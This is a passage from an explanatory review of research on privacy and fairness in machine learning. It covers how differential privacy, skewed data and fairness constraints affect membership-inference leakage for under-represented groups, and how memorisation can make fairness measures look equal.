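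The result was slightly different for celebrity photographs, whose imbalances are real. Without DP, the techniques improved accuracy and average privacy, with the attack AUC falling from 0.62 to 0.59. But they made the model less fair, as the classifier exaggerated gender differences more than before (a bias of 0.019 instead of 0.011). DP alone hardly affected this bias, which was 0.013.

Skewed data also seemed to weaken DP's protection. On the skewed CIFAR-10, the attack AUC was 0.82 at ε = 8, compared with 0.53 on the ordinary version. Some of this gap may be an artefact, because the training images had a different mix of colour and grey from the test images. If the attacker's non-members came from the test sets, the attacker could have detected that difference instead of membership.

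The researchers also tried deleting the 5,000 images that were easiest to attack and retraining the classifier, and they repeated this twice. Attacks remained about as successful because other images became vulnerable each time. Accuracy fell, and bias tended to rise, probably because many of the deleted images came from under-represented groups.

### Who remains exposed

There are few recent tests of generative models, and most measure the quality or content of the output without checking which groups' data leaks. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) did check this in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*. They compared attacks on unusual records, records with a rare label, and records chosen at random. The attacker saw the published synthetic texts, and in some tests also had similar data or access to the generator.

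Without DP, the best attacks on the unusual and rare records had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.83, and random records were about as easy to identify. DP reduced leakage for both groups, but less for the unusual and rare records, so the groups' exposure became less equal. The AUC for the unusual and rare records was still 0.55 to 0.65, and attackers could identify up to about 18% of them at a false-positive rate of 5%. These figures are for the best of 32 ways of scoring a record, so the lowest may partly reflect chance, but this affects the random records too.

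Under differential privacy, a tenth of the records accounted for about 40% of the remaining leakage. Sun and colleagues found no feature that predicted which records these would be, and the records differed between generators and even between releases. A data holder therefore cannot solve the problem by finding the vulnerable people in advance, and some of the apparent concentration may be due to chance.

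Classifiers also expose some groups more than others. In *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025), they tended to memorise images from groups that broke a misleading pattern in the data, such as waterbirds photographed on land, and attackers could more easily identify those images as training data. Not every dataset showed a difference in memorisation between groups. For generators of medical images, *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (2026) proposes testing privacy and fairness together, but warns that its indicator can miss memorisation or flag it where there is none.

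### When fairness increases leakage

Making a model fairer can also weaken privacy. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, Chang and Shokri (2020) trained classifiers whose error rates for each true outcome had to be nearly equal across groups. They measured leakage for the subgroup served worst by a classifier trained without this constraint. That subgroup had only about 25 training records in an artificial dataset and made up 2.7% of a dataset of law students' records.

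| Data | Classifier | Accuracy on the subgroup's training records | Accuracy on its unseen records | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Ordinary | 48% | 42% | 61% |
| Artificial | Fair | 81% | 54% | 68% |
| Law students | Ordinary | 43% | 11% | 71% |
| Law students | Fair | 54% | 12% | 82% |

The classifier met the rule largely by memorising. Among the law students, its accuracy rose by 11 points on training records from the subgroup the rule was meant to help, but by only 1 point on the subgroup's unseen records. The subgroup also became much easier to attack. Chang and Shokri tuned the attack with the true membership list, which inflates the attack's accuracy in small subgroups, but they did so for both classifiers.

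One fairness method, which adjusts the trained classifier's answers without changing the classifier itself, did reduce leakage. On the artificial data, attack accuracy for the subgroup fell from 64% to 55%. But the method achieved equality by cutting another subgroup's accuracy on training records from 86% to 48%.

Memorisation can make a model look fair for a simple reason, which Pepin, Igel and Selvan (2024), in *When Can Memorization Improve Fairness?*, analyse for classifiers. Common fairness measures compare averages. Suppose a classifier is right about 90% of group A and 70% of group B. If it then becomes perfect on two-thirds of group B and does not change for the rest, its accuracy on the group is

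2/3 × 100% + 1/3 × 70% = 90%

The groups are now exactly equal on this measure, although a third of group B gets the same poor service as before. If group B is a tenth of the population, memorising less than 7% of the population is enough to hide the difference.

Banning all memorisation would also be unfair, because by Feldman's theorem a learner that does not memorise rare examples loses accuracy on the groups they come from. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, therefore want training methods that separate valid but unusual examples from errors, keeping the unusual examples for fairness and suppressing the errors for privacy. This would protect people whose records contain mistakes, but not someone whose record is correct and unique, because the model has to memorise that record to serve others like them. Feldman's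 argument also implies that a learner can't always tell valid but unusual examples from errors.
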